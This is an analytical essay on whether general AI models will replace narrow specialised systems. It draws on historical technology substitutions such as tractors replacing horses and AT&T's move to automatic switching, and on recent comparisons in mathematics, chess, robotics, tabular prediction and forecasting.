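
Old technologies that persisted are easy to find because people still use them. Suppose people in some field used 100 technologies in 1900 and still use 10 of them. A historian looking for old technologies in use today will find those 10, and every example will have lasted more than a century, even though the other 90 have disappeared. The reviewer for American Scientist (2007) thought that Edgerton had chosen some of his examples for their vividness rather than for what they contributed to his argument. Edgerton's examples disprove the claim that new technologies always eliminate old ones, but they don't show how often old ones last.

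Edgerton's book also mentions many technologies that have almost disappeared. Engineers used to calculate with slide rules, companies processed data with punched-card machines, and mechanical computers predicted the tides. General-purpose digital computers took over the work of all three. These cases are closer to the question about AI than horses or bicycles are, since in each a machine that could do many tasks replaced one built for a few.

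The evidence for complete substitution has a similar weakness, because researchers who fit S-curves tend to choose newcomers that succeeded. Electric vehicles made up about 20% of Berlin's motor taxis between 1907 and 1918, well past the few per cent at which Fisher and Pry expected a newcomer to go on to replace the older technology, but petrol cars displaced them anyway. Electric cars were then limited to small niches, such as British milk delivery, for most of the century, before recovering to about a quarter of new car sales worldwide in 2025, by the IEA's count. For most of that time, a collection of successful substitutions would have left them out.

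Fressoz's evidence is less vulnerable to this problem because he considers the major raw materials together instead of selecting only those that remained in use. Edgerton similarly wants historians to study all the inventions of a period, whether or not they later succeeded, and points out that most are never used. To find out how general AI affects narrow systems, researchers could list every narrow system that a group of hospitals or banks used in 2020, then track each one's share of the work and the amount of work it does. A survey that started with the systems still running today would make narrow systems look lasting, however many others had been abandoned.

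## Why some old technologies stay in use and others disappear

People often have good reasons to keep an old machine after a better one appears. They have already paid for it, it may still do some jobs better, and replacing it can mean changing many other things designed around it. When these reasons no longer apply, even a very common technology can disappear, as the farm horse and the telegram did.

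### Equipment already paid for

The economist W. E. G. Salter explained in 1960 why old and new factories can compete in the same market. Førsund and Hjalmarsson (2008), in *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement*, set out his reasoning. The owner of an old plant can't recover what it cost to build, so it is worth running as long as the product's price covers running costs such as wages, energy and materials. An investor considering a new plant needs a price that will cover the cost of building it as well. An owner should therefore keep the old plant as long as

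running cost of old plant < running cost of new plant + capital cost of new plant

For example, an old plant might cost $0.40 per unit to run. A new one would cost $0.15 per unit to run, but building it would add $0.30, for a total of $0.45. The owner should keep the old plant, even though the new one costs less than half as much to run. If the cost of building the new plant falls to $0.20 per unit, its total cost falls to $0.35 and the owner should replace the old one.

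Old plants can also become unprofitable when other firms build new ones, because the added supply lowers the price. A plant that costs $0.40 per unit to run will close if the price stays below that. Rising wages can also make old plants unprofitable. *Costs of Production and Labour Productivity* (Zakariah Ab. Rashid, 1991) compared Malaysian industry's average production methods from 1978 and 1983 by working out what each would cost at the same prices. The older methods generally needed more labour and cost more overall. Between 1978 and 1987, wages more than doubled while the price of materials rose by about 30%, so methods that used a lot of labour became relatively more expensive.

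Salter's rule applies to AI, but the costs are different. Developing a narrow system is expensive, and its owner can't get that money back by switching it off. Factory machinery eventually wears out and has to be replaced, at which point the old design loses the advantage of being already paid for. Software does not wear out, so a bank may never reach that point with its fraud filter, although it will have to update the filter as criminals change their methods.

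The replacement may also need very little capital, because the bank can rent a general model instead of building one. The main obstacle is then the cost of switching. Suppose the filter costs $20,000 a year to run, a general model would cost $8,000 a year, and switching would cost $60,000. If the bank expects to use the new system for four years, switching adds $15,000 a year, for a total of $23,000, so keeping the filter is cheaper. Over six years, switching adds only $10,000 a year, so the general model is cheaper. A bank that expects to make another costly change soon therefore has more reason to keep its filter.

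### Retreating to a niche

An old technology can lose most of its market and still be the best choice for some customers. Adner and Snow (2010), in *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, distinguish two ways a firm can respond without adopting the new technology. In a "racing" strategy, it improves the old technology to try to hold off the new one. In a "retreat" strategy, it concedes much of the market and aims the old technology at customers who still prefer it. Adner and Snow argue that staying with an old technology can be a rational choice rather than a failure of management.

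Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, gives two examples of old technologies that survived in niche markets. One-way pagers were still popular in hospitals because their signals worked better around complex medical equipment and interfered with it less. Many audio enthusiasts preferred the sound of vinyl records to digital recordings. Similarly, mechanical watches survive because some buyers value the workmanship, even though cheap quartz watches keep time more accurately.

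Recreation gave horses a particularly large niche. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites a US government survey that counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in January 1999, almost all of them kept for recreation. More than 3.2 million lived on farms, more than in 1960, although farmers had long since stopped relying on them for power.

Some of these niches are safer than others. A hospital could give up its pagers once another device worked as well around its equipment. A more accurate quartz watch doesn't threaten mechanical watches, because people who buy them aren't mainly looking for accuracy. Most narrow AI systems are more like pagers. People use a fraud filter almost entirely for practical reasons, so it can last only in uses where it is more accurate, cheaper, faster or more dependable than a general system. A better general system could later take over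 those uses too.

### Sailing ships and steam

Sailing ships are a famous historical example of Adner and Snow's racing strategy. In his 1935 book *Inventing the Ship*, S. C. Gilfillan observed that sailing ships reached their peak just as steamships were about to replace them, and he attributed this partly to the steamship. W. H. Ward named this the "sailing ship effect" in 1967 and claimed that sailing ships had improved more in the 50 years after steamships appeared than in the previous 300.

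The usual explanation is that makers of the old technology work harder when they risk losing customers. They can also borrow advances from the new one. For example, if steam engines lead to better ironworking, shipbuilders can use it on sailing ships too.

John Howells challenged the evidence in 2002. He argued that sailing ships and steamships served different parts of the market in the 1860s and 1870s, so they weren't direct competitors. Sailing ships may have improved because the firms that ran them were competing with one another. Sandro Mendonça later argued that sailing ships were modernised before steamships were an effective rival. Other researchers have built a mathematical model that produces the sailing ship effect, but the model only shows that the effect could happen.

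An old technology can also seem to improve when it has only lost the uses it was worst at. Suppose sailing ships average 10 knots on a windy route and 5 knots on a calm one, and make half their voyages on each, for an overall average of 7.5 knots. If steamships take over the calm route, the average for sailing ships rises to 10 knots, even though the ships are no better. A study of narrow AI could make the same mistake if it measured the average accuracy of the narrow systems still in use each year, because organisations would probably have replaced the worst ones first.

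Borrowing from general models is a more convincing reason to expect narrow AI systems to improve than extra effort by their developers. Developers can build narrow systems from general models, so progress in general models gives them better material to work with, even if they do not feel threatened. Borrowing helps a firm that sells scan-reading systems keep up with general models, but the firm will fall behind if its own improvements are smaller than those of the models it borrows from.

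### Telephone operators and everything around them

An old technology may be hard to remove because so much else depends on it. The telephone company AT&T employed operators who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic alternative in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the change took so long, using company records, newspapers and census data.

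AT&T had strong reasons to automate. With n subscribers, the number of possible connections between them is

n(n − 1)/2

A telephone network with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, and one with 45,000 has just over a billion. In a big city, operators had to pass calls between many switchboards, which made the service slower and more expensive. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce.

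AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no worthwhile savings, partly because telephone operators had become fast and accurate. Machines did not match them on speed and errors until the late 1910s.

AT&T also had to change much of the rest of its business. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped confused callers and dealt with emergencies. Without them, AT&T needed other ways to do these jobs, as well as new telephones, directories and sometimes buildings. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial could send only numbers, so AT&T printed letters next to the numbers on the dial to let callers spell the start of the exchange's name.

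Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might not automate one task at a time. In a version with invented figures, each activity costs $1 before savings. Automating call switching saves 15 cents, and automating the activity's own work, such as billing, saves another 15. Doing both the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves 20 cents more because they fit together. The activity therefore costs 80 cents with both done by hand, 85 cents with only one automated, and 50 cents with both automated.

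| Call switching | Other work | Cost of the activity |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | $0.80 |
| By machine | By hand | $0.85 |
| By machine | By machine | $0.50 |

Automating only the switching makes the activity more expensive, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator. Automating everything saves 30 cents, but the firm has to pay for all the new equipment at once.

These connections help explain the first 30 years of delay better than the next 60. Once AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, the size of the city mattered most. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least begun to use dial telephones, compared with 31% of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller ones. Small exchanges had few possible connections between subscribers, so automation saved them much less. The last local exchange to change over served Santa Catalina Island in California, which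 had about 2,000 residents.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and competition might have made it move faster. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to make the same change, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so these examples don't show how long competing firms would have taken.

Many narrow AI systems are easier to replace than AT&T's operators were. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a distinction between AI that fits into an existing process, such as fraud detection, and AI that needs a new process around it. A fraud filter receives payment details and returns a score, so it is easy to install but also easy to swap for another system that returns a score. A system that schedules a hospital's operations is harder to remove because surgeons, wards and suppliers plan around it.

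Even a simple filter becomes harder to replace over time, as more rules come to depend on its scores. A bank may have a rule that staff check every payment the filter scores above 80. If a new model uses a different scale, the rule could send staff ten times as many payments, or hardly any. The bank has to test and adjust every rule that uses the score before it can switch safely.

General AI may need fewer changes to its surroundings than the dial telephone did. AT&T had to teach its customers to dial because its machines couldn't understand speech. A machine that understood speech could have answered like an operator, and callers could have kept their old telephones and habits. General systems that can read ordinary documents and use software designed for people have a similar advantage, which should be greatest in work that people now do. This flexibility matters less where a narrow system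 exchanges data directly with other software.

### How the tractor replaced the horse

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and only about 3 million by 1960. Over the same period, the number of tractors rose to more than 4.5 million. The change looks complete in hindsight, but Olmstead and Rhode's figures show that many farms used both for decades:

| Year | Farms with tractors | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
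|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

In 1940 tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of the pulling power on farms, but about four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor also kept horses or mules. Counting farms instead of measuring pulling power would have made the horse still look dominant.

Farmers could not do without horses until tractors could do all of the horses' jobs. Early tractors were a narrow technology compared with horses. The huge tractors of the 1900s could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops, so farmers still needed horses for that. The McCormick-Deering Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor that could do this work, went on sale in 1924. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors better at hauling, another job horses had done. Gross finds in *Scale versus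 Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that tractors spread rapidly in the uses that suited them but did not spread more widely until their design became more general.

Horse prices also fell, and by 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 price, after adjusting for inflation. Tractors also freed land that had grown food for horses, and the resulting larger harvests made feed cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the tractor thus made horses more competitive for a time. This may be why earlier researchers often found that tractors and horses cost about the same to use.

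Low prices kept existing horses at work but discouraged people from breeding more. Olmstead and Rhode found that a lasting 10% fall in the price of a grown horse, relative to the cost of raising one, reduced the ratio of colts to all horses and mules by about 7–9%. By 1931 breeders were producing only about half the colts needed to keep the population steady. The average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

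*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) puts more weight on wages and on improvements to the tractor. Horses needed a lot of human labour, so they became expensive to use when farm wages doubled in the 1940s. With wages held at their 1910 level, the paper's model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. Holding the price of horses at its 1910 level made almost no difference, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using them.

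This result does not completely contradict Olmstead and Rhode, whose argument also depends on cheaper feed. Manuelli and Seshadri's test seems to have changed only the price of horses. Their model also predicted that the number of horses would fall much faster after 1940 than it did. It assumes that farmers can rent exactly the power they need each year, so it leaves out the possibility that a farmer keeps a horse because he already owns it.

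A farm horse needed food and care every day, even when it wasn't working. A mature one ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, so keeping one in case a tractor broke down was expensive. An unused computer program costs almost nothing to store, so a bank can keep its old fraud filter as a backup long after replacing it. But the filter gradually becomes less useful if nobody updates it, and updating it takes skilled labour. Higher engineers' salaries would make updates more expensive, though AI that does some of the engineers' work could make them cheaper.

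### The telegram

For a long time, the telegram was the quickest way for the public to send a written message over a great distance. The telephone replaced it for conversation, and fax machines and email later replaced it for documents and short messages. By the time Western Union ended its telegram service in 2006, telegrams were no longer an ordinary way to communicate.

Falling demand raises the cost of each telegram but lowers the price of a horse. A telegram service needs offices, lines, operators and messengers, and much of the cost of these stays the same however many messages people send. If these fixed costs are $1 million a year, a million telegrams must each bring in $1 to cover them, but 10,000 telegrams must each bring in $100. The company can close offices to save money, but the service then becomes less convenient and loses more customers. Horses became cheaper as demand fell,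 and a farmer could go on using one even if all the neighbours had bought tractors.

A narrow AI system can resemble either one, depending on who keeps it running. Like the farmer, a bank that runs its own filter on its own computers can keep using it after other banks have switched. A bank that rents its filter from a supplier depends on the supplier's other customers, who help pay the engineers. If most of them leave, the supplier may have to raise its price or close the service. A widely used product could therefore disappear quickly while an older filter that one bank built for itself survives.

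Horses and telegrams both needed a lot of labour, and newer technologies eventually took over nearly all the work that had paid for it. But no single invention was good enough to do this straight away. Farmers had to wait for better tractors, and the telegram's customers left for several different technologies, so people who relied on the old technology had many years to adjust.

### Entering many niches at once

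General AI could replace specialised systems much faster than cars replaced horse-drawn carriages. Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, links the speed of a substitution to how long existing equipment lasts and how quickly industry can produce and sell the replacement. In the data he discusses, cars began to outnumber carriages around 1915. Manufacturers had to build each of those cars, but a company that has trained a general model can offer it to a bank, a hospital and a law firm on the same day if it has enough computers to run it.

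In the past, an old technology that lost one market could often move to another. The number of horses working off farms in the United States fell from about 3.5 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, but horses were still useful on farms. When California farmers traded in their horses for tractors, Caterpillar dealers shipped the horses to the South. Few farmers there had tractors, partly because designs suitable for cotton were only just appearing. The extra horses lowered horse prices and made tractors less attractive.

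Narrow AI systems may not have similar niches in which they can stay useful. It took several decades and many separate inventions before tractors could do the horse's various jobs, but one improvement to a general model can make it better at thousands of tasks. A company that sells specialised translation software to hospitals, courts and publishers could lose its advantage with all three in the same year. The nearest precedent is the general-purpose digital computer, which replaced slide rules and punched-card machines.

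A technology may be able to do a job long before it takes the job over. AT&T's engineers knew how to automate telephone exchanges in 1919, but they had to convert the exchanges one at a time, and each conversion needed new equipment and preparation. A general model might become good enough for a thousand tasks on the same day, but the organisations that do those tasks might take anywhere from a week to several decades to switch. How long each organisation takes will depend more on its switching costs than on what the model can do.

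Low copying costs also help the older systems compete. A company that has already paid to develop a narrow system can cut its price almost to the cost of running it and still earn more than if it stopped selling. Customers may then keep the system for years, but other companies will not develop a new one if they expect to sell it at that price. Similarly, horse breeders produced fewer colts because existing horses had become so cheap.

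New investment in a technology is a better early sign of decline than the amount still in use. By the mid-1920s, animals made up only 15–30% of new investment in power for American farms, but they still supplied 60% of the farms' pulling power in 1930. For AI, the equivalent measure would be the share of organisations that choose a narrow system when they automate something for the first time. If that share fell sharply, narrow systems could be in decline even while most existing ones were still running.

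## Do general models match specialised ones at their own tasks?

General models have overtaken specialised systems in competition mathematics and programming, but they still lose badly to chess engines. In robotics, each kind of system does better at some tasks. These results can become outdated quickly, because a general model can go from nearly useless at a task to the best available within months.

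### Mathematics and programming

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It had learned by attempting millions of problems and building on the proofs that passed. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

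A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. The comparison is imperfect because the problems differed between the two years and Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. AlphaProof kept one advantage, since a computer can check its Lean proofs but people had to grade the general models' prose.

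Programming contests allow a closer comparison. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming and a hand-designed strategy for choosing which programs to submit. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidate programs. The strategy grouped them by their outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and picked 50 programs to submit per problem, the contest's limit. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, this earned 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have earned 362 points and a gold medal.

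OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, a later general model, without the hand-designed strategy. It scored 396 points with 50 submissions. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing that program's answers with those of its fast one. This result closely fits Sutton's bitter lesson, since a more general method overtook one full of human ideas. However, o1-ioi was itself an adapted general model, and o3 might have done even better with a good strategy added. The comparison shows that better training made the strategy unnecessary for a gold medal, but not that specialisation has no value.

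General models have since gone well beyond school contests. Tier 4 is the most difficult part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98%. No specialised system held the earlier record, so Astra did not displace one, but a specialist could now improve on its score by at most two points.

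### Chess and StarCraft

Chess is the clearest case of specialised systems staying ahead. Players' strength is measured by Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means winning about 91% of the points.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several models play 32 games each against eight chess engines of different strengths. They also built Queen, a chess model that joins a small language model to a network from the chess engine Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives the rating of the Leela network on its own.

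| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without looking ahead | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

By the formula, the Leela network should win about 99% of the points against Gemini. A full chess engine also searches through future moves, which makes it stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for the engine Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, although these ratings are on a separate scale for computers.

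Newer general models have not closed the gap. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public list, had Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243 in mid-November 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. General models had improved very quickly up to early 2026, from 148 for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) to 1334 for o3 (April 2025) and 2178 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026). The top rating has risen by only 65 points since then, which is well within the margin of error because Gemini 4 Carbon had played just 13 games.

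These ratings are too rough to rank general models against one another. With the same "high" reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 in the Princeton experiment and 1587 on the public list, both far below an engine's rating.

General models are better at explaining chess than at playing it. Bhaskar and colleagues had explanations graded from 1 to 5 on how well they used chess concepts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61 to Queen's 2.76. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, so it graded its own explanations, but Gemini also scored higher than Queen. A student might reasonably use an engine to choose the move and a general model to explain it.

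A general model can also play a game by writing a narrow program for it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave several general models one hour each to write programs that play the strategy game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. An hour is very little time, so this result is a poor guide to what the same models could write in a month.

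### Robots

The November 2026 robotics experiment in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* used BEHAVIOR 2026, a simulation of 100 household tasks such as cooking hot dogs, installing a modem and putting shoes on a rack. The bank of specialised models succeeded in 40.6% of 1,000 trials, against 27.2% for the shared model. The specialised models completed 80 of the tasks at least once, while the shared model completed 70.

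The bank had an advantage because the task was already known, whereas a household robot would have to recognise the task before choosing a model. If the wrong model always failed and the right one succeeded 40.6% of the time, the bank would still beat the shared model's 27.2% as long as the robot chose correctly more than 67% of the time (27.2/40.6). That should be easy for tasks as different as cooking hot dogs and installing a modem.

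How the researchers chose the models is a bigger concern. They picked a model and its settings for each task, and the results come from selected batches of tests with only ten trials per task. Picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates how good that model is. For example, if five models each have a true success rate of 30%, the best of them in ten trials will score about 47% on average. If the researchers used the same trials to choose the models and to score them, some of the 13-point gap is luck. Tuning the bank's settings for each task may also explain part of its lead.

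Both sides of this experiment used models that only control robots. Two other studies put general models such as GPT-6 Astra directly in charge of a simulated robot, with no extra training in robotics. In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on the 42 tasks of a benchmark called RoboDojo, with 50 trials of each. They compared it with the published results of 40 specialised models, the best of which was DM0.5:

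| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's average was higher than that of any specialised model, but its lead depends on the open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would be ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%. The differences on single tasks are larger. Astra stacked blocks according to spoken-style instructions in 40% of trials, while no specialised model managed more than 2.7%. It never inserted tubes into a rack successfully, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. Astra also received written descriptions of the tasks and their scoring, which the specialised models did not get.

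GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about five months before Astra, succeeded in 0.88% of trials on the same tasks. Anyone testing general models on RoboDojo in spring 2026 would have concluded that they could barely control a robot.

A month later, *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar split for four general models on another benchmark, RoboColiseum. Three of the four beat every listed specialised model at following instructions and at spatial reasoning. All four did worse than every specialised model at handling objects (0.39 to 0.47 out of 1, against 0.63 to 0.66). None of the general models could stack bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim. Two specialised models had the highest overall scores, 0.775 and 0.769, but Claude Opus 5.5 was just behind at 0.763.

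If general models understand the task better and specialised ones control movement better, combining them should help. The BEHAVIOR researchers added a more general model to detect failures and suggest corrections, along with software to help it diagnose them. Success rose from 40.6% to 45.4%. In the competition's hidden test, a memory limit forced them to use a much smaller coordinating model, and the combined system succeeded in 32.05% of trials, against 30.95% for their robot model alone. The benefit of a coordinator may therefore depend on how capable it is, though the hidden test did not include the larger one.

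### Tables, forecasts and proteins

Much of the data that businesses use comes in tables, with a row for each customer or payment. For two decades, the best way to make predictions from a table was usually gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Developers tuned the trees separately for each task. Tabular foundation models instead train in advance on a huge variety of tables. Given a new table with some of the answers filled in, they can predict the rest without further training. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that the best of these models now rank well ahead of gradient-boosted trees on two broad benchmarks.

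A tabular foundation model is much broader than a fraud filter, but it works only with tables and can't write a letter or hold a conversation. A bank might therefore replace its fraud filter with a model that can handle any table and still not be using general AI.

Language models that read a table as text have a weaker record, though the evidence is older. Rezaee finds that they do best with only a handful of examples, because they can use what they learned in earlier training about, say, income and age. Gradient-boosted trees overtake them as more examples become available. Some impressive results were also misleading. Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, seemed to beat specialised methods by 5 to 15 percentage points. Researchers later found that some of its test data had been in its training data, and that a version of the same underlying model with no table training reached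 92% of its accuracy.

General models can improve predictions from tables without making the predictions themselves. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), coding agents rewrote the steps that prepare data for a tabular foundation model, but left the model unchanged. Out of 51 datasets, the number on which the system beat all its rivals rose from about 10 to as many as 26. The specialised model still made the predictions, so better agents made it more useful.

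In an influential 2024 study, Tan and colleagues tested whether language models help to forecast a series of numbers, such as hourly electricity demand. They took three well-known forecasting systems that passed their numbers through a language model, removed the language model or replaced it with something simpler, and compared the results on 13 datasets. In most comparisons the versions without a language model were more accurate, and they needed far less computing time.

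Tan and colleagues ran two further checks that helped to explain why. They replaced what the language models had learned from text with random values, and the systems did as well or better, so they had apparently learned nothing useful about forecasting from the text. They also shuffled the order of the past numbers. This should ruin a forecast of electricity demand, which rises and falls with the time of day, but the systems' predictions barely changed.

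This was strong evidence against those three systems, but it is now mostly of historical interest. Their language models were from the generation of GPT-2 and the early Llama models, and they processed numbers without reasoning about what the numbers meant. A current general model could read that a factory is about to close and lower its forecast of local electricity demand, an ability the test did not measure.

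Forecasting has since moved towards models trained on many different time series. Rezaee describes Chronos, which borrows its design from language models but reads no text, and TiRex, which had the best results on a broad forecasting benchmark without using a language model. Chronicle learns from text and numbers together from the start, but its developers have tested only a small version. As with tables, the strongest competition for single-purpose forecasting systems has come from broader models that still work with only one kind of data.

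The evidence that specialised models lead in protein structure prediction comes from older results. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins with close to laboratory accuracy, and the leading entries in the field's 2024 prediction contest built on AlphaFold. Rezaee's conclusions about protein structure draw on just two studies, of SaProt and a similar model, and neither compared a current general model with AlphaFold. The general science model Intern-S1-Pro did beat a specialised model on questions about protein fluorescence and function, but predicting the position of every atom is a very different task.

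### Eight ways to replace a model

Rezaee's review covers nine kinds of data, including tables, networks, images, chemistry and computer code, and gives a separate verdict for each of its eight senses of "replace":

| Sense | What the language model must do | Rezaee's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Predict as accurately | Sometimes, with few examples |
| Statistical | Learn from as few examples | Not established |
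| Computational | Use as little computation for the same accuracy | No |
| Robustness | Cope as well with unfamiliar data | No |
| Structural | Make the same use of structure in the data | No |
| Practical | Be as cheap, fast and well calibrated | No |
| Universal | Handle many kinds of task without a redesign | Partly |
| Orchestration | Direct specialised models effectively | Yes, increasingly |

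Rezaee is most concerned with structural replacement. A railway network, for example, is the same whatever order we list its stations in. A specialised model for networks can have this fact built in, so that reordering the list never changes its answer. A language model can explain that the order doesn't matter and still give a different answer when the order changes. In one experiment Rezaee cites, researchers kept the network, the question and the model the same, and changed only how they described the network in words. Accuracy varied by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

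A buyer may not need structural replacement. If a general model answers questions about a railway correctly 99.9% of the time, regardless of the order in which the stations are listed, how it arrives at the answers matters little to the railway company. But a model that did well on a test with only one ordering could fail when the company's software changes the order. The company can check for this by shuffling the list in its own tests, which is far easier than studying the model's inner workings.

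Rezaee also finds that when specialisation seems to have disappeared, it has often moved to another part of the system. Chemists tried models that read molecules as strings of letters, but the smaller models had trouble with rings and branches until developers connected them to tools that represent a molecule as a network of atoms. In Queen, a more recent example, a language model plays chess with the help of the network from the Leela chess engine. Bhaskar and colleagues found that when they replaced this network with a written description of the board, an early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514 and it lost all 32 of its games. Most of its skill came from the engine's network, though someone counting products might conclude that a language model had replaced a chess engine.

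The review has important limits. Rezaee screened the papers alone, and when a second rater applied the same rule, the two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 12 comparisons he relies on most, only four controlled or reported how much computation each side used, and another four gave one side information that the other lacked.

The age of the evidence is a more serious problem for judging current systems. Only 29 of the 186 papers are from 2026, and many of the models in the review are several generations old. For instance, the review cites a result in which leading models correctly predicted the output of a short Python function only 67% of the time, which predates the general models that won gold medals in mathematics. The review is better evidence about why language models have struggled with certain kinds of data than about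 whether the latest ones still do.

### What separates the two groups

General models have done best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people write problems down in words or symbols and a computer or an expert can check the answers. People have written a great deal about how to solve such problems, and developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers. Gripping the rim of a bowl or predicting where atoms will sit depends on physical or numerical detail that people rarely put into words.

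Rezaee gives a similar explanation. He thinks language models do well when writing the data out as text preserves its important relationships. Text can capture a maze drawn on a grid quite well, but not the exact shape of a bowl.

Chess doesn't fit either explanation. A short line of text can fully describe a position, people have written thousands of books on chess, and every game has a clear result. Both explanations predict that general models should be excellent at chess, yet they lose easily to a specialised network that evaluates only the current position.

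One possible reason is that AI companies have much stronger commercial incentives to train general models on mathematics and code than on chess. If so, general models could catch up in any field where developers decide to put in the effort. Intern-S1-Pro's results on proteins support this view, since its developers had trained it on the same underlying biological data as the specialised model it beat.

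General models may have overtaken the specialised systems that were easiest to overtake. AlphaProof and o1-ioi were new and already relied on general language models, whereas programmers have been improving chess engines for decades. The success of general models in mathematics and programming may therefore be weaker evidence about fields with mature specialised systems, such as chess or protein structure prediction.

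A third possibility is that some tasks need many quick, exact judgements, which are awkward to make by reasoning in words. A chess engine can compare millions of positions, and a robot hand has to adjust its grip many times a second. For such tasks, more training might help a general model less than adding a specialised component. This explanation most favours narrow systems, but the evidence so far does not rule out the other two.

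### What would settle the matter

Rezaee proposes an experiment with artificial tasks whose rules the researchers know. They would make the tasks steadily more complex, give a general model and a specialised one the same information and examples, and measure

gap = error of the general model − error of the specialised model

Suppose the models answer questions about railway networks. With 10 stations, the general model might be wrong 2% of the time and the specialised one 1%. If the figures for 100 stations were 20% and 2%, the gap would have grown from 1 percentage point to 18, which would support Rezaee's view that complex structure favours specialised designs. If the gap stayed at 1 point, that would count against his view.

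Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with larger models. A general model's error might fall from 20% to 10% as it grows, but if the specialised model's error fell from 12% to 2% over the same range, the gap would stay at 8 percentage points and the general model would not be catching up. Rezaee found no study of language models that had measured this gap as both kinds of model grew.

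Artificial tasks make it easier to find out why one model outperforms another, but a bank wants to know how the models perform on its own payments. It could use payments made after the general model's training ended, so the model could not have seen them. The bank could test the model working alone, writing and running its own code, and calling the bank's existing fraud filter, with a separate test for each. It would also test the filter alone on the same payments.

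If the general model working alone caught as much fraud as the filter, with no more false alarms, it would have matched the filter. If it did so only by writing code, it would have built a new narrow system to replace the old one. If it needed to call the filter, the bank would have good reason to keep the filter running, even if customers and staff dealt only with the general model. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever a much better general model came out, since the result on RoboDojo reversed in the five months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

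## When is a narrow system still worth building or calling?

Suppose a general model catches as much fraud as a narrow fraud filter, with no more false alarms. The filter may still be the better choice for a bank if it is cheaper to run, answers faster or behaves more predictably. But if the bank doesn't already have one, those advantages have to be worth the cost of building it.

### The break-even point

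Let F be the cost of building a specialist model, c_s the cost of each call to it (each time someone uses it) and c_g the cost of a call to a general model. Over n calls, the specialist costs F + n × c_s and the general model costs n × c_g. The specialist is cheaper once n is greater than

F / (c_g − c_s)

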